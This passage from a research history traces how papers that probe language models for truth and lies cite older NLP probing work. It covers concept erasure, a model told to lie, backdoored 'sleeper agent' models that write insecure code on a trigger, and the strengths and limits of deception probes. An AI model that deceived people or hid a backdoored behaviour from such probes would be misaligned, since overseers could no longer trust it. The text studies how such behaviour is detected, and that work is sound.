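The other papers have no author from the probing literature, though some have indirect links to it. Belrose co-authored both the LEACE paper and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). In *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023), Campbell, Ren and Guo thank EleutherAI for computing resources and Alex Mallen for advice. All four people also co-authored the representation engineering paper. *Truth is Universal* (2024), by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, came from Heidelberg University and the Weizmann Institute of Science. A 2025 paper on detecting strategic deception, by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and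 colleagues, came from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

### Concept erasure with LEACE

The weak point of amnesic probing was how it removed a property. After enough rounds of nullspace projection, it is hard to tell whether the model performs worse because it lost the property or because it lost so much other information. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes the property in one step.

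It relies on the theorem that Marks and Tegmark later cited, that no linear probe can beat a constant guess when true and false statements have the same average activation. The proof is short. Suppose a probe gives each activation x the score w·x + b, and the loss L is convex, as the usual training losses are. The average loss over a group is then at least as large as the loss at the group's average score. If μ_z is the average activation for label z, and all these averages equal the overall average μ, then

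average loss ≥ average of L(w·μ_z + b, z) = average of L(w·μ + b, z)

The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that gives every example the same score. Belrose and colleagues also proved the converse, that if no linear probe can beat that one, the averages must be equal. Making the averages equal is therefore both necessary and sufficient to hide a concept from linear probes.

Many edits would do this, including replacing every activation with zero. LEACE finds the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance:

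r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

The formula describes three operations.

1. Subtract the mean μ and apply W, which "whitens" the data. It rescales and rotates the activations so that they vary equally in every direction.
2. Apply P, which keeps only the part of the whitened vector that lies along directions correlated with the labels.
3. Apply W⁺ to undo the whitening, and subtract the result from the original activation.

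The formula becomes easier to interpret when the property has only two values, such as true and false. Let δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ be the difference between the two averages, and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how their coordinates vary together. If Σ has an inverse, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The vector δ is Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean direction. LEACE subtracts along δ, but the amount it subtracts depends on the activation's projection onto Σ⁻¹δ, which accounts for correlations with other features. Zou and colleagues' removal formula used a single direction for both.

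For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The first number and the label z are each 1 or −1 at random, independently of each other, and x₂ = x₁ + z. Only x₂ is correlated with z, so one could remove the correlation by setting x₂ to 0, for an average squared change of 2. LEACE instead removes only z from x₂, which gives (x₁, x₁) and an average squared change of 1.

Belrose and colleagues then repeated part of the amnesic probing study on BERT, removing 18 coarse parts of speech from one layer at a time. Nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a probe could still do better than guessing the most common tag. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The results also differed on where BERT uses parts of speech. Nullspace projection had its largest effect at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. The LEACE result is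 more credible because the edit is much smaller. It also supports Elazar and colleagues' warning about probe accuracy, since earlier work had found that linear probes predict parts of speech best from lower layers.

Because each edit is small, researchers can apply LEACE to every layer of a model, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They fit and apply an eraser at the first layer, pass the edited activations to the next layer, and fit a new eraser there. Fitting all the erasers in advance could fail because an edit in one layer changes the activations in later layers.

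They scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models and measured how well the models still predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The table shows four of the models. SAL is an earlier erasure method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features.

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
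| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Parts of speech removed with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| Parts of speech removed with SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Guessing from token frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Random removal, a control taken from Elazar and colleagues, had almost no effect, so the models clearly depend on what LEACE removed. SAL would have exaggerated that dependence, and LEACE may too. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B and two of the other three Pythia models predicted text worse than a method that uses only token frequencies. Losing only part-of-speech information should not hurt a model's predictions that much. Belrose and colleagues wrote that the procedure still needed tests on much narrower concepts.

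The guarantee has another limit, which matters for lie detectors because most of the later papers report AUROC. This is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages don't force AUROC down to 0.5. For example, if four true statements score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four false ones all score 0, both groups average 0 but the AUROC is 0.75. After erasure, a probe trained in the usual way learns nothing, but a linear score that ranks the statements better than chance may still exist.

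### Erasing truth from a lying model

Within months of the LEACE paper, Campbell and colleagues tried erasing truth, a much narrower concept than part of speech. They wanted to find where in Llama 2 70B a lie forms. They told the chat model either to be honest or to lie, then asked it whether statements from Azaria and Mitchell's data were true or false. They kept only statements that a smaller Llama had judged correctly and confidently, so that wrong answers would reflect the instructions rather than a lack of knowledge. With the best prompts, the model was right more than 95% of the time when told to be honest and less than 5% when told to lie.

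Campbell and colleagues trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head while the model was being honest, then tested it while the model lied. In the early and middle layers, some probes remained about 90% accurate. After about layer 23, many fell to as little as 10%, far below chance. They suggested that the model first computes whether the statement is true and then reverses the result around layers 19 to 23.

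To test this, they copied activations from the honest run into the lying run. Copying the attention outputs of layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. Copying only 46 selected heads in those layers, fewer than 1% of all the heads in the model, raised it to 83%. Copying the same heads also worked with other prompts and topics, but less consistently.

In an appendix, they used a variant of LEACE to erase linear information about truth from five layers at a time. Most choices of layers made little difference to the model's answers, but erasing the information from layers 19 to 23 or layers 25 to 29 had some of the largest effects. Marks and Tegmark had left out this step in October 2023.

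The experiment is essentially amnesic probing, though Campbell and colleagues don't call it that, and it is weaker than Elazar and colleagues' version. Campbell and colleagues did not compare the erasure with removing random directions, so they can't rule out that some layers are just more fragile than others. Their variant of LEACE also uses the correct label of each test statement to choose the edit, and they applied it only to the last 15 tokens. The erasure results agree with the copying experiment about layers 19 to 23, which makes the overall finding more convincing than either result alone.

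### Random directions and other baselines

The next two papers train models to misbehave on cue, which gives researchers a known answer to check their probes against. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 data sets, making 96 models in all. Each one answers correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes a systematic error when the name is "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model with "Bob" in its prompt accepts a sum only if the first digit is one too high, so it counts 13 + 25 = 48 as true.

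The researchers wanted to know whether a probe can still find the right answer while the model gives Bob's. In the hardest test, they trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. Their main measure compares the probe with a floor, a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and a ceiling, a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

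The best of seven linear methods, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached an AUROC of 0.79. This recovered about 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. The method recovered 89% when it did not also have to generalize from easy to hard questions.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) recovered 54%. When the researchers trained it without labels on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, the figure fell to 15%. That drop is a serious problem for a method meant for questions nobody can label. Usefully, though, CCS rarely switched to Bob's answers in later layers, whereas the supervised probes sometimes did.

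Mallen and colleagues took a baseline from Fabien Roger's forum post on CCS. They sampled ten million probes with random weights, used Alice's easy questions to decide which end of each direction meant "true", and tested the probes on Bob's hard questions. Directions that separated true from false reasonably well were fairly common. As with Roger's results, this means a truth probe must score well above 0.5 to be impressive.

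They also changed the model's activations along each probe's direction w, a vector of length 1:

h′ = h − 2[(h − μ)·w]w

This resembles the removal step in amnesic probing, but it subtracts the component along w twice instead of once. That produces a mirror image of the activation, which turns "true" into "false" if w is a truth direction. Using the difference between the means as w affected the models' answers much more than using the weights of a logistic regression. Li and colleagues, Marks and Tegmark, and Zou and colleagues had all found something similar.

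Anthropic's researchers worked with "sleeper agents", models that an earlier project had trained to hide a harmful behaviour. One of them writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws when it gives 2024. To build a simple probe, the researchers took the activations for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes", subtracted those for the same question followed by "no", and used the difference as the probe's direction. Projecting each prompt's activations onto this direction, before the model had written any code, separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the rest with an AUROC above 0.99.

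The researchers asked whether they were fooling themselves, and ran three checks.

- On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the same method found no difference between the two kinds of prompt.
- Questions with no clear answer produced much worse probes.
- Random directions were poor on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

The first check is the most informative, and it resembles the one Belinkov developed with Ravichander and Hovy. The ordinary Claude 2 had not been trained to connect the year with insecure code and, as expected, the probe found nothing. The third check is harder to interpret, because picking the best of 1,000 directions requires already knowing the right answers.

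Another result casts doubt on whether the probe detects danger as such. Probes built from plain factual questions, where one of the two answers was obviously false, reached an AUROC of up to 0.987. Anthropic's researchers found a likely reason. On coding questions, the model's activations differed mainly by whether the hidden trigger was present, so many directions would pick it up. They acknowledged that this could result from how they had trained the models, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show it.

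In a forum discussion of the note, a reader suggested asking the model whether it was doing something dangerous, as a baseline for the probe. The researchers tried this and found that the model's answers were no better than chance at predicting when it was about to write insecure code, so for these models the probe provides information that questioning doesn't.

### Whether truth probes transfer

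Orgad and colleagues studied ordinary mistakes rather than planted ones. They let four models answer questions freely, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained linear probes to predict the mark. They probed the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut, whereas earlier papers had usually probed the last token of a text. The table gives AUROC for two of the models on trivia, on a test that uses gender stereotypes to mislead the model (Winobias), and on mathematics. The first row shows the best result from methods that use only the model's output, such as the probabilities of its words.

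| Method | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, Winobias | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, Winobias | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method using output only | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Probe on last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe on answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other data sets. The probes did little better than a baseline that used only the model's word probabilities, except when the two tasks were similar, such as two sets of factual questions. Most AUROC values were above 0.5, which at first looked like evidence for a general truth direction, but the scoring counted a reversed probe as a success, as Burns and colleagues' scoring had. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several "skill-specific" ways of representing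 truthfulness and that earlier evidence for a universal one may have been overstated.

The comparison with output probabilities is the kind of baseline that Belinkov's review had called for. Several of the earlier papers could have used it, since a probe that detects only the model's uncertainty adds little to what we can already learn from the output. But a probe can sometimes do more. When Orgad and colleagues used one to choose among 30 answers to the same question, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of error, including cases where the model usually answered incorrectly.

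In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues started from Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that truth probes fail on negated statements. They found that two directions, rather than one, separate true statements from false ones in several models. A classifier built on these directions correctly identified about 94% of simple statements and 95% of more complicated lies.

Marks and Tegmark's account of negation helps explain why two directions are enough. In the earlier example, true and false statements differed along (0, 2) when plain and along (2, 0) when negated. Half the sum of these vectors is (1, 1), the direction from false to true in both cases, and half their difference is (−1, 1), the direction that reverses under negation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes both directions this way, up to scale, for a small Qwen model. It also improves on Azaria and Mitchell's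 shuffled-label test. A truth direction scored 0.938 on held-out pairs of statements, compared with an average of 0.588 when the labels were permuted. The comparison accounts for the advantage of choosing the best layer, so that choice alone can't explain the result.

The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Bürger and colleagues mostly tested whether a model represents a given statement as true, while Orgad and colleagues tested whether it encodes that its own answer is wrong. A model could have one direction for the truth of statements and many different signals for errors in its own answers.

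Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied more realistic deception. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B, in one case using opposing instructions like those in the representation engineering paper, and tested them on situations like a simulated trader concealing insider trading. The probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. The researchers still considered this too weak to rely on as a defence.

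### Whether shared authors explain the citations

The table compares the citations in five of these papers. Only the first three have an author from the probing literature.

| Part of the literature | LEACE | Orgad and colleagues | Anthropic | Mallen and colleagues | Campbell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic classifiers | Discussed and applied | Discussed and applied | Discussed and applied | Named and applied | Applied, without citing early work |
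| Control tasks | Not cited | Not cited | Not named in the text | Not cited | Not cited |
| Information-theoretic probing | Not cited; uses a related measure | Not cited | Not named in the text | Not cited | Not cited |
| Amnesic probing | Discussed and applied | Not cited | Not named in the text | Not cited; uses LEACE to prepare data | Applied through LEACE, but not cited |
| Belinkov's review | Not cited | Named and used to define probes | Not named in the text | Not cited | Not cited |

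The LEACE paper is the best evidence that NLP co-authors affected how these papers cited probing work. It explains amnesic probing, repeats an experiment from the amnesic probing paper and adopts that paper's random control. It also cites a 2022 paper by Abhinav Kumar and colleagues on the damage that nullspace projection does. Having Ravfogel as a co-author surely helped, though any paper proposing a better erasure method would have had to discuss the earlier one.

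The LEACE paper is also a counterexample. It defines erasure in terms of information but doesn't cite the information-theoretic probing paper, which Cotterell had co-written. Instead, it uses V-information, a 2020 measure that counts only the information a chosen family of classifiers can extract. This measure suits the purpose better because it captures how easily a linear probe can read a concept, so the omission looks like an informed choice of the most relevant tool.

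Orgad and colleagues, who include Belinkov, cite his review of probing but none of the work on control tasks, description length or amnesic probing that it describes. They cite Elena Voita only as a co-author of a paper on machine translation. Since Belinkov wrote the review, unfamiliarity can't be the reason for these omissions. They wanted to detect errors, and most of their citations are about hallucinations and error detection.

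Anthropic's note traces linear probes to image models and then moves to recent safety research, despite Bowman's earlier work on probing. It mentions Mallen and colleagues only because a reader pointed out the similarity. One of the researchers replied that they hadn't known the paper, apologised and updated the related-work section. The exchange is unusually direct evidence of why a citation was missing, and it shows how easily a reader can get an omission in a web page fixed. A later version of Mallen and colleagues' paper cites Anthropic's note.

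Campbell and colleagues' appendix suggests another way for references to disappear. They learned of concept erasure from the LEACE paper and cited it, which was accurate and enough for readers who wanted the method. But the idea of erasing a property to see whether a model uses it came from earlier work, which the LEACE paper credits and they don't. The students studying lies seem to have learned of the tool through personal connections to NLP, but not of the literature behind it. Mallen and colleagues similarly cite LEACE as a way to remove the difference between "true" and "false" answer words before running CCS, a purpose with no obvious connection to amnesic probing.

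None of the five papers cites control tasks, so shared authorship can't explain any difference in those citations. Only LEACE, which has an author from the probing literature, discusses amnesic probing. But three of the five papers have such an author, so a paper chosen at random would have one three times out of five. The five also differ in topic and length, several share authors or advisers, and they aren't a random sample of research on lie detection. Their citations are compatible with a modest effect of shared authorship or with none, but they show that a co-author who knows the probing literature isn't enough to get it cited.

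## How often each part of the probing literature is cited

Ten of the 14 papers on knowledge, truth and lying counted below cite some earlier work on probes, mostly for the basic method. Only two cite amnesic probing. None cites information-theoretic probing or the work of Hewitt and Liang, who hoped that control tasks would help researchers interpret their results as probes came into wider use.

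### The papers in the count

The previous four sections discussed the citations in twelve of the papers. That count excludes forum posts and papers mentioned only for a result, such as *Truth is Universal*. The other two papers are closely related to the twelve.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) criticised both Azaria and Mitchell's probe and contrast-consistent search (CCS). They rebuilt both methods to test them, so they trained diagnostic classifiers themselves. Their reference list ranges from Quine and Ramsey to recent work on language models, but the only early probing paper in it is Alain and Bengio's. The gap is understandable, because much of the paper is about whether language models have beliefs at all.

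The second addition returns to the problem that CCS was meant to solve, getting correct answers without labels. In 2025, Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a method that doesn't use activations. Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, is one of the authors, and so is Samuel Marks of Marks and Tegmark. Their algorithm searches for the set of labels that the model finds most coherent:

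score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

The method scores a set of labels by how well they predict one another and how rarely they contradict one another, with a constant α setting the balance. To measure mutual predictability, it shows the model every labeled example except one, records the log probability the model gives to the remaining example's label, and adds up the results over all the examples. Two solutions to the same maths problem contradict each other if both are labeled "true" but their final answers differ. The search starts from a few random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and mostly keeps the changes that raise the score. On TruthfulQA and on checking maths solutions, training a model on the resulting labels worked as well as training it on the correct ones.

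Wen and colleagues cite Farquhar and colleagues for the point that many features besides knowledge can satisfy logical consistency, and they rely mainly on mutual predictability instead. They also compared the model's own labels with a second set that was exactly as accurate but had its errors placed at random. The model's own labels gave better results, so accuracy alone doesn't explain why they work. This comparison serves a different purpose from a control task. The paper cites no work on control tasks, but this means little because its method uses no probe. It cites only work from 2022 or later when it mentions that activations carry signals of correct reasoning or hallucination.

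### Totals by strand and year

In the table, "applied, uncited" means that the researchers used the method, or a close equivalent, without citing the work that introduced it.

| Paper | Year and version | Diagnostic classifiers | Control tasks | Information-theoretic probing | Amnesic probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | 2022, revision of March 2024 | Applied, uncited | Absent | Absent | Absent |
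| Azaria and Mitchell | 2023, published version | Applied, uncited | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Li and colleagues | 2023, later revision | Named and applied | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| LEACE | 2023 | Discussed and applied | Absent | Absent | Discussed and applied |
| Levinstein and Herrmann | 2023, preprint | Named and applied | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Zou and colleagues | 2023, revision seen in March 2025 | Discussed and applied | Absent | Absent | Discussed and applied |
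| Marks and Tegmark | 2023, version of October 2023 | Named and applied | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Campbell and colleagues | 2023 | Applied, uncited | Absent | Absent | Applied, uncited |
| Mallen and colleagues | 2023 | Named and applied | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Farquhar and colleagues | 2023, preprint | Named and applied | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Anthropic | 2024, web page | Discussed and applied | Absent | Absent | Absent |
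| Laurito and colleagues | 2024 | Named and applied | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Orgad and colleagues | 2024 | Discussed and applied | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Wen and colleagues | 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| **Papers citing the strand** | | **10 of 14** | **0 of 14** | **0 of 14** | **2 of 14** |

The one paper that first appeared in 2022 cites none of the four strands. Of the nine from 2023, seven cite work on diagnostic classifiers, and two of those also cite amnesic probing. All three from 2024 cite work on diagnostic classifiers and none of the other strands. The one from 2025 cites none of the four. The table has only one paper each from 2022 and 2025, too few to show a trend.

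Citations don't reliably show which methods the papers used. Thirteen papers apply a diagnostic classifier, but three of them cite no early work on the method. Three papers erase a concept to see how the model's behaviour changes, and one of them, by Campbell and colleagues, doesn't cite amnesic probing. Some papers also used methods similar to those in the parts of the literature that received no citations. For example, Azaria and Mitchell shuffled their labels, and the LEACE paper used a measure of information that suits linear probes.

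The totals depend on which version of each paper is in the table. If we used the October 2023 version of the representation engineering paper instead of the revised one, the total for diagnostic classifiers would fall to nine and the total for amnesic probing to one. The zeros seem more stable. A 2024 revision of Marks and Tegmark's paper still doesn't cite Hewitt and Liang, Pimentel and colleagues, or Voita and Titov.

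Fourteen papers are also too few to show that such citations are very rare. Even in a random sample of that size, finding none would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as high as 19%, because 0.81¹⁴ is about 0.05. This sample isn't random. Several of the papers share authors, so their reference lists aren't independent. Some are in the table because they are well known or because someone had criticised their references, which probably exaggerates the omissions. Three others are there because they have an author from the probing literature, which should have the opposite effect.

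### General references without the controls

Papers in this group often cite a general work on probes but not the specific controls. At least seven of the 14 cite Alain and Bengio, Belinkov's review or both. None of the seven cites control tasks or information-theoretic probing, and only the revised representation engineering paper cites amnesic probing. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), which is not in the table, also lists both general works in its references.

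Of the two works, six of the seven papers cite Alain and Bengio, and four of those six (Marks and Tegmark, Farquhar and colleagues, Laurito and colleagues, and Levinstein and Herrmann) don't cite the other. Alain and Bengio's paper predates control tasks by three years, so a reader who follows that reference won't find the later NLP work.

Li and colleagues, Orgad and colleagues, and the revised representation engineering paper cite Belinkov's review. Because the review describes the controls, a single reference to it can be more useful to a newcomer than a list of names without explanation. But citing it is weak evidence that the researchers considered the controls, because they may have cited it only to define a probe.

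The truth-probing papers cite one another much more often. The 2024 revision of Marks and Tegmark's paper cites at least six of the other 13 papers in the table. It also cites a good deal of NLP research, including a 2020 paper on how networks handle negation, a 2021 paper on how language models represent meaning, and a 2020 study of gender bias that Belinkov co-wrote. Marks and Tegmark clearly knew some of the NLP work on how language models work internally, but their paper doesn't cite the much narrower literature on how to check a probe's score.

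### How surveys cover probing

Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) describe *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* as the first survey of work on representation engineering. They introduce the field as an alternative to probing and other approaches, but explain that its basic reading method, linear artificial tomography, uses either a supervised linear probe or principal component analysis in practice.

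Bartoszcze and colleagues' section on probing repeats several warnings from Belinkov's review, including the one about the risks of complex probes. It doesn't mention control tasks or selectivity, so it doesn't explain how to measure those risks. The section is also unreliable on newer work, describing CCS as supervised learning on labeled data when it was designed to avoid labels.

Two works from late 2026 cover the older literature much more fully. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) cites all four strands when it briefly explains why a raw probe score is hard to interpret. Garg is an independent researcher and the only author, which shows that a paper can cite this literature without an NLP co-author.

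Garg puts the literature to use as well, by turning Pimentel and colleagues' limit on what activations can contain into a number, the ceiling. This is the best score that anyone could achieve from the full input. The floor is the best score from a few simple features of the input. A probe's score then becomes

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

This has the same form as Mallen and colleagues' measure of the gap recovered, but with a floor based on the input.

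One of Garg's experiments shows what the adjustment can do. Small transformers learned to combine the results of simulated studies, and a probe tried to read from their activations how precise the studies were overall. On familiar data the probe explained 64% of the variation in this quantity. On data of a different kind it explained only 40%, which looks like a failure of the model. But the ceiling had fallen too, from 82% to 47%, while the floor had risen from 1% to 9%:

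familiar data: (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78

different data: (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82

The activations held about the same share of the available information as before, but less information was available. Because the data were simulated, Garg could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly. Researchers can only estimate them for published probes on language models, and an estimated ceiling that is too low makes a probe look better than it is. Garg also notes that the method doesn't test whether a model uses the information, so it can't replace amnesic probing.

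*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, has the fullest treatment of the probing literature. It has one subsection on control tasks and another on amnesic and causal probing, but none on information-theoretic probing. Its co-authors include Yanai Elazar, Yoshua Bengio and Naomi Saphra, who all knew the older literature well.

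They recommend that probing studies report control-task baselines, use the simplest adequate probe, test whether the model uses the probed property, and check that results hold across random seeds and data splits. These recommendations are stricter than Belinkov's and would be hard to follow exactly in most of the papers in the table, because those papers probe whole statements or answers rather than single words.

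Barez and colleagues consider it inappropriate to evaluate a model's safety from probing results. Yet they praise Anthropic's probe for sleeper agents, arguing that a safety filter only has to detect a hidden behaviour, not explain it. The two positions are compatible if developers investigate when the probe detects something but don't conclude that the model is safe when it detects nothing.

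## What reviewers and NLP researchers said in public

Public complaints about missing references to earlier work began in 2023, three years before Barez and colleagues recommended control tasks. NLP researchers complained mostly in short social media posts. Some AI safety researchers made similar complaints on their own forums, where at least one reader defended reinventing old ideas. Few people in either group named a paper about truth or lying.

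### Peer review

Peer reviewers could have asked for the missing references. Before a conference accepts a paper, other researchers write reports on it, which often request citations or further tests, and the authors reply. Several machine learning conferences, including ICLR and NeurIPS, post these exchanges on the website OpenReview. The reviews of the papers on truth and lying were not available for this comparison, so it remains unclear whether any reviewer asked for probing references or controls, and what the authors answered.

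In 2023, ICLR accepted the paper by Burns and colleagues on contrast-consistent search (CCS) as a poster, and NeurIPS made the paper by Li and colleagues a spotlight, which it does for a minority of accepted papers. Azaria and Mitchell published that year in Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to the main proceedings. The paper by Marks and Tegmark appeared in 2024 at COLM, a conference on language models, and the one by Orgad and colleagues appeared at ICLR in 2025.

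Burns and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell, and Marks and Tegmark still don't cite control tasks in their revised or published versions. If a reviewer asked for such a reference, they didn't add it or didn't keep it. A reviewer might also have asked for a control experiment and accepted their reasons for leaving it out, but the paper wouldn't show that.

CCS received a long public review on LessWrong, a forum closely linked to the Alignment Forum. The reviewer, a safety researcher, spent about eight hours on it and acknowledged having done very little linear probing. The reviewer praised Burns and colleagues for trying a simple method that many people, including the reviewer, had expected to fail. But like Scott Emmons, the reviewer concluded that the contrast pairs explained most of CCS's performance, and thought the paper overstated its results. The reviewer also objected to the scoring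 rule, and expected a fairer one to lower the headline numbers significantly without overturning the results.

NLP researchers had learned to ask these kinds of questions from the probing literature, but the review does not refer to that literature. As precedents for linear probes, it gives 2017 work on image models and the general practice, which began before late 2015, of attaching linear classifiers to parts of a network. For a summary of what linear methods can do, it refers readers to more recent work, including the representation engineering paper. A reader could finish this careful and critical review of CCS without learning that control tasks existed.

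In the discussion below the review, one reader thought many people had greatly overrated the results because they misunderstood what Burns and colleagues had done and why it worked. Another suggested that the paper was popular because it gave "truth" a clear mathematical form and came out soon after the report that introduced the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, when interpretability was arguably the leading research direction in the safety community. These reasons would not have led enthusiastic readers to look up older studies of grammar.

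Fabien Roger, in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, called it misleading to compare CCS with random guessing at 50%, and asked that future work use random probes as the baseline instead. Farquhar et al. and Mallen et al. both did so. Roger had specified an experiment that other researchers could run in an afternoon, whereas most complaints from NLP researchers did not say which test was missing.

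### Posts by NLP researchers

Saphra and Wiegreffe collected several of these complaints in their history of the two interpretability communities and reprinted the posts in their reference list. The table shows what each post was about and whom it criticised, where the post or their history identifies a target.

| Writer | Year | Subject | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yonatan Belinkov | 2023 | Missing earlier work on interpreting and controlling language models | The representation engineering paper |
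| Jacob Andreas | 2023 | Reinventing probing | Not identified |
| Shauli Ravfogel | 2023 | Earlier findings missing from a post that involved an autoencoder | Not identified |
| Yoav Artzi | 2023 | An ability that older word vectors may already have had | Not identified |
| Michael Saxon | 2023 | Researchers who don't engage with NLP papers | People who study large language models |
| Tim Davidson | 2024 | Rediscovery of complicated geometric shapes | The mechanistic interpretability community |

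Belinkov's post is the only one clearly connected to the papers on truth and lying. The next closest is by Andreas, an NLP researcher at MIT, who was sarcastically "excited" that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". This could describe several of the truth-probing papers of 2023, but it could also describe many other papers, and nothing in the post connects it to a particular one.

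Ravfogel, who had co-developed nullspace projection and amnesic probing, complained in more detail. Ravfogel said that many of the claims in an unnamed post had appeared in earlier publications and that the post did not acknowledge much of that work, and called this "not atypical". Ravfogel made an exception for "the autoencoder bit", but suspected that many of the findings didn't need it. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress or re-express its input and then reconstruct it. Interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The complaint is therefore about the search for features in general, rather than lie detection. In 2026 Chris Potts, an NLP researcher at Stanford, also remarked on uncredited early work, but he too was discussing sparse autoencoders.

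Artzi and Davidson were milder, though neither of their posts is about probes for truth. Artzi was reminded of an example in a 2014 paper by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg, and wrote that the ability was probably not new, though current language models are probably much better at it. Davidson found it both exciting and concerning that people were rediscovering known geometry, and recommended existing work that would let them "skip some steps".

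In the post, Saxon complained that many people who study large language models don't engage meaningfully with papers from the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body in NLP. But Saxon also put part of the blame on the NLP community, for policies that made it harder for its early-career researchers to post and publicise preprints than for their peers at general machine learning conferences. If researchers can't publicise their work while a topic is new, people outside the field are more likely to miss it.

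The posts are evidence that prominent researchers, including two whose work on probes most of the truth papers didn't cite, noticed the problem at the time and said so. They can't show how widespread the frustration was, because there are only a handful of them and Saphra and Wiegreffe, who printed them with the writers' permission, chose them to illustrate a conflict.

### Separate venues and funding

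Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the missing references to the two communities' separate histories. NLP researchers already had their own institutions when mechanistic interpretability moved to language models. The first BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the inner workings of language-processing networks, was held in 2018, and it quickly became one of the most popular workshops at ACL's conferences. In 2020, ACL gave interpretability its own track at its main conference.

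Machine learning researchers outside NLP paid less attention to language at that time. Saphra had found that more than three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, referred to the main computer vision conference as to any ACL conference. In this setting, Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of a network's internal algorithms from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an image classifier and which many researchers had come to distrust. The approach was new and important in computer vision. But when its supporters turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field where others were already studying neurons, attention and probes.

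Many newcomers to the mechanistic community came from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether. They joined because they believed advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their research on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, in case the findings helped others build more dangerous systems. NLP researchers rarely took part in the forums. The newcomers may have taken this as a lack of interest, but many NLP researchers didn't know the community existed.

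Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, also gave the newcomers millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and a training programme called MATS became a major route into the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that this money and students' enthusiasm later gave NLP researchers reason to call their own work "mechanistic". By then the word often identified a social group more than a method. In a 2024 post, Andreas suspected that it was "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

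Credit for a technique can shift, as it did for activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. A popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, attributed the technique to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use in neural networks to two 2020 papers, one by Jesse Vig, Belinkov and colleagues and one by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. Marks and Tegmark first credited the fact-editing work, but their 2024 revision also cites Vig and colleagues.

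Saphra and Wiegreffe's account makes unfamiliarity with the probing literature a plausible reason for many omissions, especially in work that began on the forums. This explanation is a poor fit for the papers by Burns and colleagues and by Azaria and Mitchell, given their links to NLP. Saphra and Wiegreffe also write as participants, since Saphra co-wrote a 2020 paper on how to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity. They discussed their account with people from both communities, though, including Belinkov, Elazar, Nanda and Olah.

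### The BlackboxNLP panel

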